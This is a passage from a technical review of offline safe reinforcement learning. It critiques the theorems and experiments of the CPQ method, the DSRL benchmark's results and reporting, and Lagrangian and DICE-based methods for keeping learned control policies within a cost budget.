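This is an ordinary backup with an extra immediate cost b. The critic therefore ends up with the correct long-run costs for an imaginary problem in which unfamiliar actions carry a surcharge. The surcharge is large for actions that the policy picks often and the log contains rarely. In matrix form,

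Q̂c = Qc + (I − γP)⁻¹ b

where Qc is the true cost, I is the identity matrix, and P holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so it adds up the present surcharge and all later ones, with discounting.

The theorem calls an action out-of-distribution if ν(a|s) is at least 1/ε times πβ(a|s), for some ε between 0 and 1. It then claims that the estimated cost of every such action reaches the budget l if

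α ≥ 2ε × max[(I − γP)(l − Qc)]

and α is not negative.

### The error in the proof

Xu and colleagues justify this condition by stating that I − γP has only non-negative entries, but in general this is true only of its inverse. For example, if two state-action pairs always alternate and γ = 0.9, I − γP has 1 on the diagonal and −0.9 elsewhere, while its inverse has about 5.26 on the diagonal and 4.74 elsewhere.

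The slip matters because the printed condition is too weak. The rows of P sum to 1, and (I − γP)Qc is just the immediate cost c, so the condition simplifies to

α ≥ 2ε × max[(1 − γ)l − c]

With l = 10, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and at least one action whose immediate cost is zero, this requires only α = 0.02. A harmless unfamiliar action that ends the trip, with ν ten times πβ, then has a surcharge of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. Nothing follows the action, so its estimated cost is also 0.1, but under the theorem it should be at least 10.

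A small change repairs the theorem. Every term of the series I + γP + γ²P² + … is non-negative and the first term is I, so each entry of the inverse is at least as large as the matching entry of I. The estimate for an action therefore rises by at least its own surcharge. For an out-of-distribution action that surcharge is at least α/(2ε). The estimate reaches l whenever α/(2ε) covers the gap between l and the true cost, so it is enough to choose

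α ≥ 2ε × max(l − Qc, 0)

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. In the example this gives α = 2 and a surcharge of 10, as required. True costs are never negative, so α = 2εl always works, even though the learner does not know Qc.

CPQ's proof closely follows the one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with the sign of the penalty reversed. The original proof correctly attributes the non-negative entries to the inverse of the matrix. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* repeated CPQ's version in 2025, including the weak condition on its penalty weight.

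Even with the algebra repaired, the theorem requires every action in ν to occur in the log, however rarely, because otherwise πβ(a|s) is zero and the surcharge is infinite. In a table, the check would still work, because nothing would hold down the estimate for a missing action and it would rise past any budget. In a neural network, however, raising the estimate for one action also changes the estimates for others, and the theorem does not limit by how much. With continuous actions, the policy hardly ever samples an action that occurs exactly in the log, so the method mostly has to deal with missing actions, which the theorem does not cover.

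### Familiar actions pay the penalty too

In Xu and colleagues' formula, the terms γP, γ²P² and so on mean that raising the estimated cost of an unfamiliar action also raises the estimates for the actions that lead to it, even familiar ones. This contradicts their expectation that a suitable α will raise the estimates for unfamiliar actions and leave those for familiar actions unchanged. Suppose the policy always edges out at the junction, and step 1 raises the estimated cost of edging out to 30, which is 1.5 times the budget of 20. Both approaches then have an estimated cost of 0.9 × 30 = 27 and fail the check, although the log contains both and neither is dangerous for a driver who waits. The penalty on the approaches disappears once the policy stops edging out.

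In long tasks the effect can be severe. Suppose all states are alike, no action has any true cost, and the policy picks an unfamiliar action on 5% of steps. With γ = 0.99 and a surcharge of b on each unfamiliar action, the discounted future surcharges from any state average 0.05b / 0.01 = 5b. The estimated cost of an unfamiliar action is then b + 0.99 × 5b = 5.95b, and that of a familiar action is 4.95b. If the budget is 10 and the automatic tuning brings the estimate for unfamiliar actions to 15, the estimate for familiar actions is about 12.5, which is also over the budget.

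In this simplified setting, every action fails the check once the policy picks unfamiliar actions on more than about 2% of steps, or about 1% with the discount factor of 0.995 that Xu and colleagues used in their experiments. In real tasks, states differ from one another, and some may still have an action that passes the check, as the junction did, from which the policy can start to improve. Still, the calculation suggests that CPQ depends on the policy mostly choosing actions like those in the log from early in training.

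### A guarantee about estimated cost

The second theorem contains two claims. The safety claim is that after enough rounds, the policy's average estimated cost is at most l in every state of the log. Xu and colleagues derive this directly from step 3, because actions with an estimated cost above l add nothing to the score the policy maximises. The derivation requires every logged state to have at least one action with a positive reward and an estimated cost of at most l. In a state without one, all policies score zero, so the policy may choose any action.

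In the idealised setting of the first theorem, the claim also holds for true cost. The penalties added to the cost estimates are never negative, so no estimate is below the true cost. A policy whose estimated cost is within the budget therefore has a true cost within it too. This argument fails for a finite log because the backups average over a limited number of records.

*VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed a similar penalty and took this sampling error into account. In its bound, the estimate can fall below the true cost by an amount inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records for that state and action. The penalty compensates if its weight is large enough relative to this error and to the ratio πβ/ν. No finite weight is enough where ν is zero, but CPQ's policy is supposed to end up with exactly those actions, because they are the ones treated as familiar.

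In the sparse-cost example of the previous section, an action's rare collision may appear in none of its 20 records. The autoencoder then does not flag the action as unusual, the cost critic estimates its cost as zero, and the action passes the check. CPQ protects against extrapolation error but does little to correct underestimated costs for logged actions.

### When zero is not a penalty

CPQ discourages an action that it predicts will violate the constraint by replacing the action's reward value with zero. This is pessimistic only if no action has a negative value, and Xu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum. If a reward function instead penalizes the agent for delay or fuel use, the replacement can make unsafe actions look better than safe ones. Subtracting 12 from the three rewards in the example gives A a value of −7, B −3 and C −1. CPQ then replaces the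 values of B and C with 0 but leaves A at −7, so the policy prefers the two actions it was supposed to avoid.

Adding a constant to every reward so that none is negative solves this problem when episodes have a fixed length. When the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts, the constant also changes which behaviour is best, because the agent receives it more times in a longer episode. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* pushes the reward estimates of unsafe and out-of-distribution actions below a threshold that depends on the range of rewards, instead of using a fixed value of zero. In its analysis, the threshold is never higher than the lowest reward.

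A second problem occurs in states where every action fails the check. All actions then score zero, so training does not favor a small collision over a large one. The cost critic may rank the actions correctly, but steps 2 and 3 discard the ranking. Such states can matter even if the policy as a whole is within the budget. Suppose the budget is 10, a car skids on 1% of trips, and the best response to a skid still has an average cost of 50. Skids add only 0.5 to the expected total cost, but every action during a skid exceeds the budget, so CPQ would learn nothing about how to steer out of it.

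*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) makes the opposite choice in this situation. It trains a separate policy to reduce cost, and lets that policy try an unfamiliar action when all the known ones are unsafe, because the unfamiliar one might be safe. Neither choice is always right. An unknown manoeuvre may be worth trying in a skid that will otherwise end in a crash, but not when the known alternatives are only slightly over the budget.

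### The reward bound

The second theorem's other claim concerns reward. The gap between the reward value that CPQ reaches and that of the best safe policy obtainable from the log is at most

4γ / (1 − γ)³ × [√((1 − γ)/γ) + √ε / g] × √δ

Here δ is the mean squared error of a single backup, and g is the smallest discounted probability that the behaviour policy gives to any state the new policy visits.

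Xu and colleagues conclude that making ε small tightens the bound, but the derivation in their full proof, in the appendix to their 2021 workshop version, implies the opposite. They state an intermediate result with ε, but their derivation of it ends with 1 − ε, and they use the stated form in the final bound. With the derived form, √ε becomes √(1 − ε), so a small ε makes the bound looser.

The check is supposed to ensure that the log contains each chosen action at least ε times as often as the new policy takes it. With ε = 0.01, the policy can take an action up to 100 times as often as it appears in the log, and so can reach states that are rare in the log. With ε close to 1, the policy can hardly depart from the log. The algorithm actually uses a threshold d, and the theory doesn't connect ε to d, so a user couldn't set ε directly.

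The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.995, the part that does not depend on ε is about 2.3 million times √δ, while the discounted reward can be at most 200 times the maximum reward per step. The bound can therefore rule anything out only if the typical error of a backup is below about 0.009% of the maximum reward per step, which is an unrealistic accuracy for a neural network.

### Three robots and a torque budget

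Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The cost at each step was the amount of torque applied to the joints, and the constraint was meant to prolong the life of the motors. The limit l on the discounted total cost was 30. With γ = 0.995, a robot that uses a constant 0.15 units of torque per step just meets this limit in the long run.

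Each log contained 2 million samples. Half came from a safe policy with low rewards, which the researchers had trained with constrained policy optimisation under the same limit of 30. The other half came from an unsafe policy with high rewards, trained without regard to cost. The researchers compared CPQ with four baselines:

- BC-Safe, which clones only the safe policy's half of the log
- CBPL, the game-like method of Le and colleagues, adapted to continuous actions
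- BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, which combine a Lagrange multiplier for cost with methods that keep the policy near the log

In Xu and colleagues' learning curves, CPQ kept its measured cost within the limit on all three robots and earned more reward than the baselines. CBPL diverged on every robot, which they attribute to large errors in its value estimates for out-of-distribution actions. BEAR-Lagrangian had one multiplier for cost and another for divergence, and the two rose in turn as the policy broke first one condition and then the other. As the multipliers grew, the reward had less influence on the policy. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its curves zigzagged for a similar reason. These results support the case against combining the two conditions, at least for logs that are half unsafe.

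CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. Xu and colleagues say this happens because the autoencoder test sometimes misclassifies familiar actions as unfamiliar, which raises their estimated costs. The penalty spreading to earlier familiar actions would have the same effect, and the experiments do not separate these two causes.

In the workshop version, Xu and colleagues also tried setting the threshold d at the 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of the autoencoder's divergences for the logged actions. The 75th percentile worked best, which means the best version of CPQ rejected a quarter of the logged actions. A strict threshold gives up useful actions and a lenient one admits actions with unreliable estimates, but the right balance is hard to find from a log alone. Xu and colleagues call d the only setting that needs tuning, but they could see the results in a simulator.

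In the experiments, CPQ also adapted to different budgets when trained on the same logs, whereas BC-Safe can only reproduce the level of cost in the safe data. Changing the budget l doesn't require new data, but it does require retraining, because l appears in both the reward backup and the policy update.

These tests fairly demonstrate the method, but under favourable conditions. Torque produces a cost at almost every step, and the cost follows directly from the action, so a critic can learn it from ordinary records. Collisions are harder to learn because they are rare and often result from something the driver did several seconds earlier. The logs also contained a million samples from a policy that already met the budget, so CPQ did not have to construct safe behaviour from mostly unsafe episodes.

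## How do the early methods compare on the DSRL benchmark?

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots, using logs they made for the purpose. A benchmark allows a broader comparison because every method uses the same logs and tests. Liu and colleagues built DSRL because they knew of no public datasets for offline learning under a cost budget. CPQ did much worse on DSRL's 38 tasks than on the three robots. Cloning the safe episodes kept to the budget more often than any other method.

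### How Liu and colleagues made the logs

| Suite | Tasks | What the agent does | Steps per episode | Logged episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | A simple robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles (16 tasks); a legged or swimming robot moves under a speed limit (5 tasks) | 500 to 1,000 | 51,709 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs or circles | 100 to 500 | 15,384 |
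| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives on roads of three difficulties in three densities of traffic | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Liu and colleagues report a total of over 75,000 episodes. The episode counts for their individual tasks add up to 76,093, which is 886 more than the total in their summary table, apparently because the table omits one BulletSafetyGym task.

For SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, Liu and colleagues recorded agents during training. They used several online safe-learning algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation and Lagrangian methods, and gradually raised or lowered the budget. They also kept the agents' behaviour fairly random so that the logs would contain a variety of actions. For MetaDrive, a rule-based driver model generated the driving data.

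They then discarded some of the logged episodes wherever many had nearly the same total reward and total cost, so that the rest were spread more evenly over the possible combinations of the two.

Thinning by outcome can distort how often things go wrong. Suppose one way of driving leads by chance to a collision with a cost of 50 on 20 of 1,000 drives, for an average cost of 1. If thinning keeps all 20 collisions but only 20 of the harmless drives, the average cost in the log rises to 25, and a critic fitted to that log will greatly overestimate the danger. This matters only when the outcome depends on chance factors that the recorded state doesn't include, because in a deterministic task every remaining record is still correct.

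### Reading a cost-reward plot

Liu and colleagues describe each log with a cost-reward plot, which shows each episode's total reward against its total cost. The plot's upper edge is the highest reward in the log at each level of cost. If that edge rises steeply, the log contains many high-reward episodes that exceed the budget.

Each dot shows the reward and cost of a single episode, but the budget limits a policy's average cost. Suppose a driver pulls out without looking and gets through nine times in ten. The plot then has nine dots with high reward and zero cost, and one with a cost of 50. The nine dots look like an ideal driver's, but the average cost is 5. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about tasks with random starting positions. Plots of those logs may show no clear conflict between reward and cost, but the training curves of the algorithms that produced the logs show it clearly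 because they average over several episodes.

### Two scores and 180 test episodes

The normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the budget, so values up to 1 count as safe. The normalised reward of a policy is

(R − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where R is its measured total reward, and "lowest" and "highest" are the extreme total rewards recorded for that task. A policy can score below 0 or above 1 if it does worse or better than anything recorded.

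The highest recorded reward often comes from an unsafe episode, so a safe policy may be unable to score 1. In the junction log, the two recorded trips earn 5 and 11, but the best possible trip without a collision earns 9, a normalised reward of only 0.67. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether a safe policy could do better. No method scored above 0.33 on the PointPush1 task, for instance, and the table doesn't show how much higher a safe policy could score.

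Liu and colleagues trained each method with budgets of 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two suites. For each budget, they used three random seeds and ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes, giving 180 test episodes per method and task. They tested the final policy rather than the best one from training, which avoids a common way of inflating results.

### The 2023 results

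Earlier sections introduced five of the seven methods: CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian (BCQ-Lag), BEAR-Lagrangian (BEAR-Lag), and behaviour cloning of every episode (BC-All) or only those within the budget (BC-Safe). The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and from targets for future reward and cost. COptiDICE reweights the logged records to match the behaviour of a better policy within the budget.

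The first three columns of figures below give normalised reward, then normalised cost, averaged over the tasks in each suite. The last two columns count tasks, using each task's cost averaged over the three budgets.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks with cost below 1 (of 38) | Of these, reward above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 | 7 |
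| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 | 28 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 | 21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 | 6 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 | 8 |

CDT earned a higher reward than BC-Safe on 35 of the 38 tasks, but it also kept its cost below 1 on only 18 of those. Liu and colleagues conclude that CDT outperforms BC-Safe on most tasks, but BC-Safe was the better choice in 2023 for someone who must not exceed the cost limit.

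CPQ's 20 safe tasks are much less impressive than they look, because on 14 of them it earned almost nothing. Three of the speed-limit tasks use the same types of robot as Xu and colleagues' experiments, in which CPQ earned more than BC-Safe on all three. In DSRL the order is reversed:

| Robot | CPQ reward / cost | BC-Safe reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.14 / 2.11 | 0.36 / 0.67 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.29 / 0.74 | 0.88 / 0.54 |
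| Walker | 0.04 / 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.04 |

The cost now measures speed instead of torque, the logs are different, and other researchers wrote and tuned the code. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes was responsible, but it suggests that CPQ's earlier success depended on the original test conditions.

### Figures that changed between versions

The 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues and the 2024 journal version give different averages in their main text. For BC-Safe on SafetyGymnasium, the preprint's main table gives an average cost of 0.60 and an average reward of 0.27, but these cover only 15 of the 21 tasks. Over all 21, the average cost is 0.75 and the average reward is 0.34. The preprint reported these figures in its appendix, and the journal version moved them into the main text.

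In MetaDrive, whether BC-Safe counts as safe depends on which driving logs are averaged. The preprint's main table uses three of the nine logs and gives BC-Safe an average cost of 1.20, which is unsafe. Over all nine logs, the average is 0.58, which is safe. Most of the difference comes from the one log on which BC-Safe far exceeded the budget, and the average over the other eight is 0.24.

The preprint's appendix also says that BC-Safe stays below the threshold on all tasks, but its own table shows seven exceptions. The journal version says only that BC-Safe meets most of the safety requirements.

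### Later methods on the same tasks

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the same protocol to evaluate a sequence model trained only on safe episodes. The model's average cost was below 1 on 35 of the 38 tasks, and its average reward in MetaDrive was 0.72, compared with 0.18 for BC-Safe.

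Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same average reward in MetaDrive at a cost of 0.29. Their reward-seeking policy, LSPC-O, chooses among actions that a generative model has learned to associate with low cost. Its cost was below 1 on all 28 tasks they tested, but they left out ten others, including CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, two of the three tasks on which Su and colleagues' method failed. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the same result on all 38 tasks would be.

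### Costs beyond anything in the log

CPQ's worst result was on CarButton2, a task in which a car has to press buttons. CPQ had a normalised cost of 12.5 there, and also the highest reward of any method, 0.37.

CPQ's average normalised cost of 12.5 on CarButton2 is too high to come from copying bad episodes. The most costly episode in the dataset has a total cost of 300. A policy that incurred 300 in every test would have normalised costs of 15, 7.5 and 3.75 under the three budgets, which average 8.75. Under at least one budget, CPQ's policies must therefore have had a mean cost above 300, higher than that of any episode they learned from.

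In MetaDrive, CPQ failed in the opposite way. Its cost was close to zero, but its average reward of −0.06 was below that of the least successful recorded drive. Koirala and colleagues, who ran CPQ on one of these driving tasks, call it "trivially safe" because it earned hardly any reward.

Liu and colleagues blame both failures on inaccurate cost estimates, since underestimates lead to risky policies and overestimates to overly cautious ones. This agrees with the theory in the earlier sections. For example, CPQ may have earned so little reward on 1,000-step drives because its penalty spread to familiar actions.

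However, Liu and colleagues inferred the diagnosis from how the policies behaved, without comparing the critics' estimates with measured costs. Bad estimates also cannot be the whole explanation, because BC-All has no cost critic, yet its normalised cost on the half-cheetah task was 13.1. The worst episode in that log costs 250, which corresponds to an average normalised cost of only 7.3. The cloned policy therefore also incurred a higher cost than any episode in its log, probably because small imitation errors accumulated.

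SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym define the circling tasks almost identically, but CDT and CPQ both had higher costs in SafetyGymnasium. CDT's cost was 0.95 with the BulletSafetyGym car and 1.73 and 2.53 with the two SafetyGymnasium versions, while CPQ's went from 0.33 to 2.29 and 2.69. Liu and colleagues suspect that SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps cause the difference. Su and colleagues instead attribute it to the logs, in which high reward goes together with high cost and there are too few examples of precise control near the boundary. Both explanations are plausible, and separating them would require changing the episode length while holding the quality of the log fixed.

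### Less data, missing data and false labels

DSRL includes three filters that alter a log in a repeatable way, so that researchers can test how a method copes with poorer data.

One filter reduces the number of episodes in the dataset. Most methods had lower costs with more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were noticeably sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT performed well even with few episodes.

Another removes episodes from a chosen region of the cost-reward plot. Removing high-reward episodes at low cost produces the tempting datasets. Removing high-reward episodes from the upper half of the cost range instead produces low-reward datasets, and training on these tended to lower the policies' costs.

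The remaining filter creates misleading outliers by changing the totals of 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost episodes to a high reward and a cost within the budget. Even a small share can seriously contaminate the safe part of a log. If 80% of the episodes exceed the budget and the filter relabels 10% of them, the apparently safe episodes grow from 20% to 28% of the log, and more than a quarter of them are unsafe. On SafetyGymnasium, these outliers sharply reduced CPQ's reward and raised its cost, which fits its reliance on the recorded costs of familiar actions.

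The outlier filter relabels episodes, keeping the dangerous states and actions but attaching a false cost to them. This is more like a faulty sensor than like luck, although Liu and colleagues present the outliers as lucky episodes in which a bad policy happens to do well. When a careless driver is lucky and avoids a collision, the record is correct, and it is useful evidence about how often carelessness leads to harm. A method could therefore handle lucky episodes well and still fail on relabelled ones.

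### What an average over three budgets conceals

Each cost in the benchmark's main table is an average over three budgets, which can hide a serious violation under one of them. For example, normalised costs of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.93, so the table would mark the method as safe on that task even though it incurred twice the permitted cost under one budget.

The problem is worst for policies that ignore the budget. A policy whose cost is always 17 has normalised costs of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40, which again average less than 1. Such a policy meets the tightest budget only if its average normalised cost is below about 0.58.

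Koirala and colleagues describe their method as agnostic to the budget. If their policies' costs are the same under all three budgets, the table presents two of the 28 results as safe even though they slightly exceed the tightest budget. LSPC-O's average of 0.60 on DroneCircle would mean a cost of about 10.3 against a tightest budget of 10, and its 0.62 on CarPush2 would mean about 21.3 against 20.

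The journal version adds standard deviations, which should reveal such differences. It describes them as covering all 180 episodes, but this cannot be right. For BEAR-Lag on BallRun, a task with budgets of 10, 20 and 40, it gives a normalised cost of 5.03 with a standard deviation of 0.0. If every episode had that normalised cost, the policies would have incurred costs of about 50, 101 and 201 under the three budgets, although the highest cost in any logged episode is 80. A constant cost of about 86 under all three budgets would give the same average, but with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The printed deviations therefore seem to leave out the variation between budgets.

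Some results are also too close to the cost limit of 1 to classify reliably as safe or unsafe. BC-Safe counts as safe on AntCircle with an average cost of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 2.67. Even if all 180 episodes were independent, the standard error would be about 0.2, so the true average could easily be above 1.

Reporting each budget separately would solve most of these problems. Su and colleagues plot reward and cost at each of the three budget levels, but each point is an average over a whole suite, so low costs on some tasks can offset a violation on another.

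### Tuning with a simulator

Before the final tests, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods by running policies in the simulator. With no cost limit, they first adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate, until the agents could complete the tasks. They then set a cost limit of 40 and searched for the best safety settings, and finally tuned the settings specific to each method. CDT used the same settings for all tasks.

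They did this to measure the most that each method could achieve, and their table is a fair measure of that. They acknowledge that tuning without interaction is an unsolved problem. A hospital or a car maker with only logged data cannot try twenty versions of a policy and keep the safest. It would have to choose the settings with off-policy evaluation, whose cost estimates fail in the same way as the critics'. A method that works tolerably under most settings could therefore be more useful in practice than one that scores better after careful tuning, but DSRL's main comparison doesn't measure how well each method works across settings.

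The budget of 40 may also have favoured some conditions over others. It is the loosest of the three budgets in MetaDrive and BulletSafetyGym, so settings that worked well at 40 may not have suited a budget of 10.

### Simulated logs and real ones

Most of DSRL's logs record learning algorithms that had reasons to explore, and the thinning spread their episodes over a wide range of costs. None of the logs comes from people or machines at work. Liu et al. warn that researchers may overfit to the three simulators, and they ask for real-world data. Su et al. and Koirala et al. report their main results on the same simulated tasks, so their improvements don't show how well the methods would work elsewhere.

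Real logs are likely to be narrower. Gao, Tu and Qin (2025) report in *Neorl-2* that deployed control systems produce extremely conservative data because they keep to a small range of behaviour. They also mention delayed effects of actions and outside influences that the controller cannot affect. They draw on years of applying offline reinforcement learning in various fields, without a particular focus on cost budgets.

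Conservative logs and delays would both cause difficulties for the methods in this comparison. A conservative log contains few violations for a cost critic to learn from. It would give BC-Safe plenty of safe episodes to copy, but BC-Safe would be unlikely to improve on them. Delays break the Markov property unless the state includes enough of the recent past. DSRL's low-reward filter produces data somewhat like a cautious operator's, but it still leaves many high-cost episodes in the log.

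Replacing the simulated logs with real ones would also remove the simulator used to check the results. DSRL measures a policy's cost by running it for 20 simulated episodes. To measure the cost of a policy learned from the records of a real plant or fleet of cars, researchers would have to let it operate the equipment, build a sufficiently accurate simulator, or estimate the cost from the log.

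## Do Lagrange multipliers and distribution correction enforce the budget better?

BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE all use a Lagrange multiplier, and all exceeded the budget on most DSRL tasks in 2023. COptiDICE also corrects for the difference between the states in the dataset and the states the new policy will visit. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 build on these ideas with more cautious cost estimates, and their papers report average costs within budgets as small as 5.

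### A multiplier at work

The Lagrangian form replaces the constrained problem with a contest between a policy π and a multiplier λ:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: R(π) − λ × (C(π) − l)

The multiplier acts as a price, in units of reward per unit of cost. After each round, the learner adjusts the price in proportion to the excess over the budget l:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C(π) − l))

Here η is a step size. Take the logged actions A (reward 5, cost 2) and B (reward 9, cost 14) from the earlier example, with a budget of 10 and η = 0.05. In each round the policy picks the action with the higher value of reward − λ × cost:

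| Round | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 | B | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 | A | 0 |

The cycle then repeats. On average it matches the best mixture of A and B, at a cost of exactly 10, but no single round produces that mixture. A learner that stops after round 2 and deploys its latest policy takes B every time, at a cost of 14.

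### BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag

Both methods add a cost critic and a multiplier to an offline learner designed for reward alone. BCQ proposes actions with a generative model of the logged data and adjusts them slightly, while BEAR penalises a policy whose sampled actions differ from the logged ones. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested versions that set the multiplier λ with a PID controller. The controller responds to the current excess cost and its trend as well as to the accumulated excess, which damps the swings in the table above.

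An offline learner cannot measure C(π), so it has to use the cost critic's estimate to update the multiplier. If the critic halves every cost, as in the earlier example, λ stays at zero and the policy always takes B. Better control of λ doesn't help, because even a perfect controller only brings the *estimated* cost to the budget. The same critic error matters more when the budget is small. If the estimate is 5 units too low, the true cost settles at 15 under a budget of 10 (50% over), but at 45 under a budget of 40 (12.5% over).

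The results at small budgets are poor. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) ran BEAR-Lag on eight BulletSafetyGym tasks with a budget of 5. BEAR-Lag exceeded the budget on seven of them, with costs 7 to 30 times the limit.

### COptiDICE: reweighting the log

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, argue that an actor-critic method with a multiplier has to solve three entangled problems at once, for the policy, the critics and λ. Their method instead optimises d(s, a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Reward and cost are then simple weighted sums:

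maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α × D(d, d_log) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ budget

D is a divergence between the new frequencies and those in the log, and α sets its weight. The Bellman flow constraint also requires the visits to each state to match the arrivals there, so that some policy could produce d.

The learner weights each record by the ratio w = d / d_log. Each of the four records in the junction log makes up a quarter of the data. For a policy that always approaches briskly and pulls out on 40% of trips, the weights are 2 for the brisk approach, 0 for the slow one, 1.2 for waiting and 0.8 for pulling out. Without discounting, the estimated cost is ¼ × 0.8 × 50 = 10 per step, or 20 per two-step trip, which is correct.

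The best weights have a closed form. If the divergence uses the function ½(w − 1)², one of the permitted choices, then

w = max(0, 1 + e/α), where e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

The learned function ν acts as a state value, and e measures how much better than expected the action was after a penalty for its cost. With α = 1, a record with e = 2 gets a weight of 3, and one with e = −1 gets a weight of 0. The final policy comes from behaviour cloning with these weights, so training never needs the value of an action missing from the log.

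Lee and colleagues found that limiting this cost estimate directly still led to frequent violations, so they limit an upper bound on it instead. The bound is the highest cost that reweighting the records can produce while the new weights respect the flow constraint and stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original data. Suppose all records have w = 1 and 2% of them have a cost of 1. Ignoring the flow constraint, ε = 0.01 allows reweighting to raise that share to about 4.3%, which makes the bound more than twice the plain estimate.

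The adversary can only reweight records in the log, so if a rare collision never occurred there, the bound on its cost is zero for every ε. The method also holds w fixed while it computes the bound, so the bound does not cover errors in w. CoinDICE, an earlier method that inspired this one, optimises w as well and has an asymptotic confidence guarantee.

Lee and colleagues tested algorithms on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1, using logs from behaviour policies with costs of 0.09 and 0.11. Only COptiDICE generally met the limit when trained on logs from the policy that exceeded it. COptiDICE also avoided violations more reliably than the alternatives on a simulated walker when 80%, 50% or 20% of the logged episodes were safe. These results did not carry over to the DSRL benchmark.

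### Correcting the policy is not enough

Kim and colleagues trace part of the weakness to states where every logged action gets a weight of zero, so weighted cloning learns nothing about how to act there. Newer relatives of COptiDICE avoid this with a "semi-gradient" update, which treats the value of the next state as a fixed target. These methods perform better on reward, but Kim and colleagues prove that the methods' weights correct only for the choice of action within each state, not for changes in how often the policy reaches that state.

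Suppose 10% of logged trips take an icy side road, where the average cost is 30, and all of them take the same action on that road. A policy that always takes the side road has a true cost of 30. The action weight is 10 at the turning but 1 on the road, where the cost occurs, so the estimated cost is 0.1 × 30 = 3. A multiplier updated from this estimate would not increase to reflect the policy's true cost.

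The CORSDICE method learns a second weight for each state and multiplies the two weights. In tests on reward, this reduced the typical error of the estimated return from 91 to 21 points for a hopping robot and from 112 to 9 for a walking one. On DSRL, CORSDICE's average cost was below the budget on all 38 tasks, compared with 12 for COptiDICE and 6 for BCQ-Lag in the same tests. BEAR-Lag was below the budget on 19, but these included all nine driving tasks, where it earned almost no reward.

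These figures are not comparable with those in the original DSRL table. Cloning all episodes ignores the budget, so its normalised cost should hardly change between papers that use the same budgets. In BulletSafetyGym, however, it is 1.35 in Kim and colleagues' results and 3.36 in the DSRL table. A looser budget in Kim and colleagues' evaluation would explain much of the gap.

### The primal-dual-critic algorithm

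Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for a guarantee under weaker assumptions than those of Le and colleagues' CBPL. In each round, their algorithm (PDCA) does the following:

1. It fits a reward critic and a cost critic that are both pessimistic about the current policy. Each critic minimises twice its worst weighted Bellman error, plus or minus a term A, which is the average value of the policy's actions minus that of the logged actions. Adding A makes the reward critic rate the policy's actions lower, and subtracting it makes the cost critic rate them as more costly.
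2. A separate off-policy evaluation estimates the policy's total cost.
3. If that estimate exceeds the limit, λ jumps to its maximum B. Otherwise λ drops to zero.
4. The policy shifts probability towards actions that score well under the critics and the current λ.

The result is a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, which solves the problem of the cycle in the first table. (The printed pseudocode for the main algorithm adds A for the cost critic too, which would make it optimistic. The paper's equation and its practical version both subtract A.)

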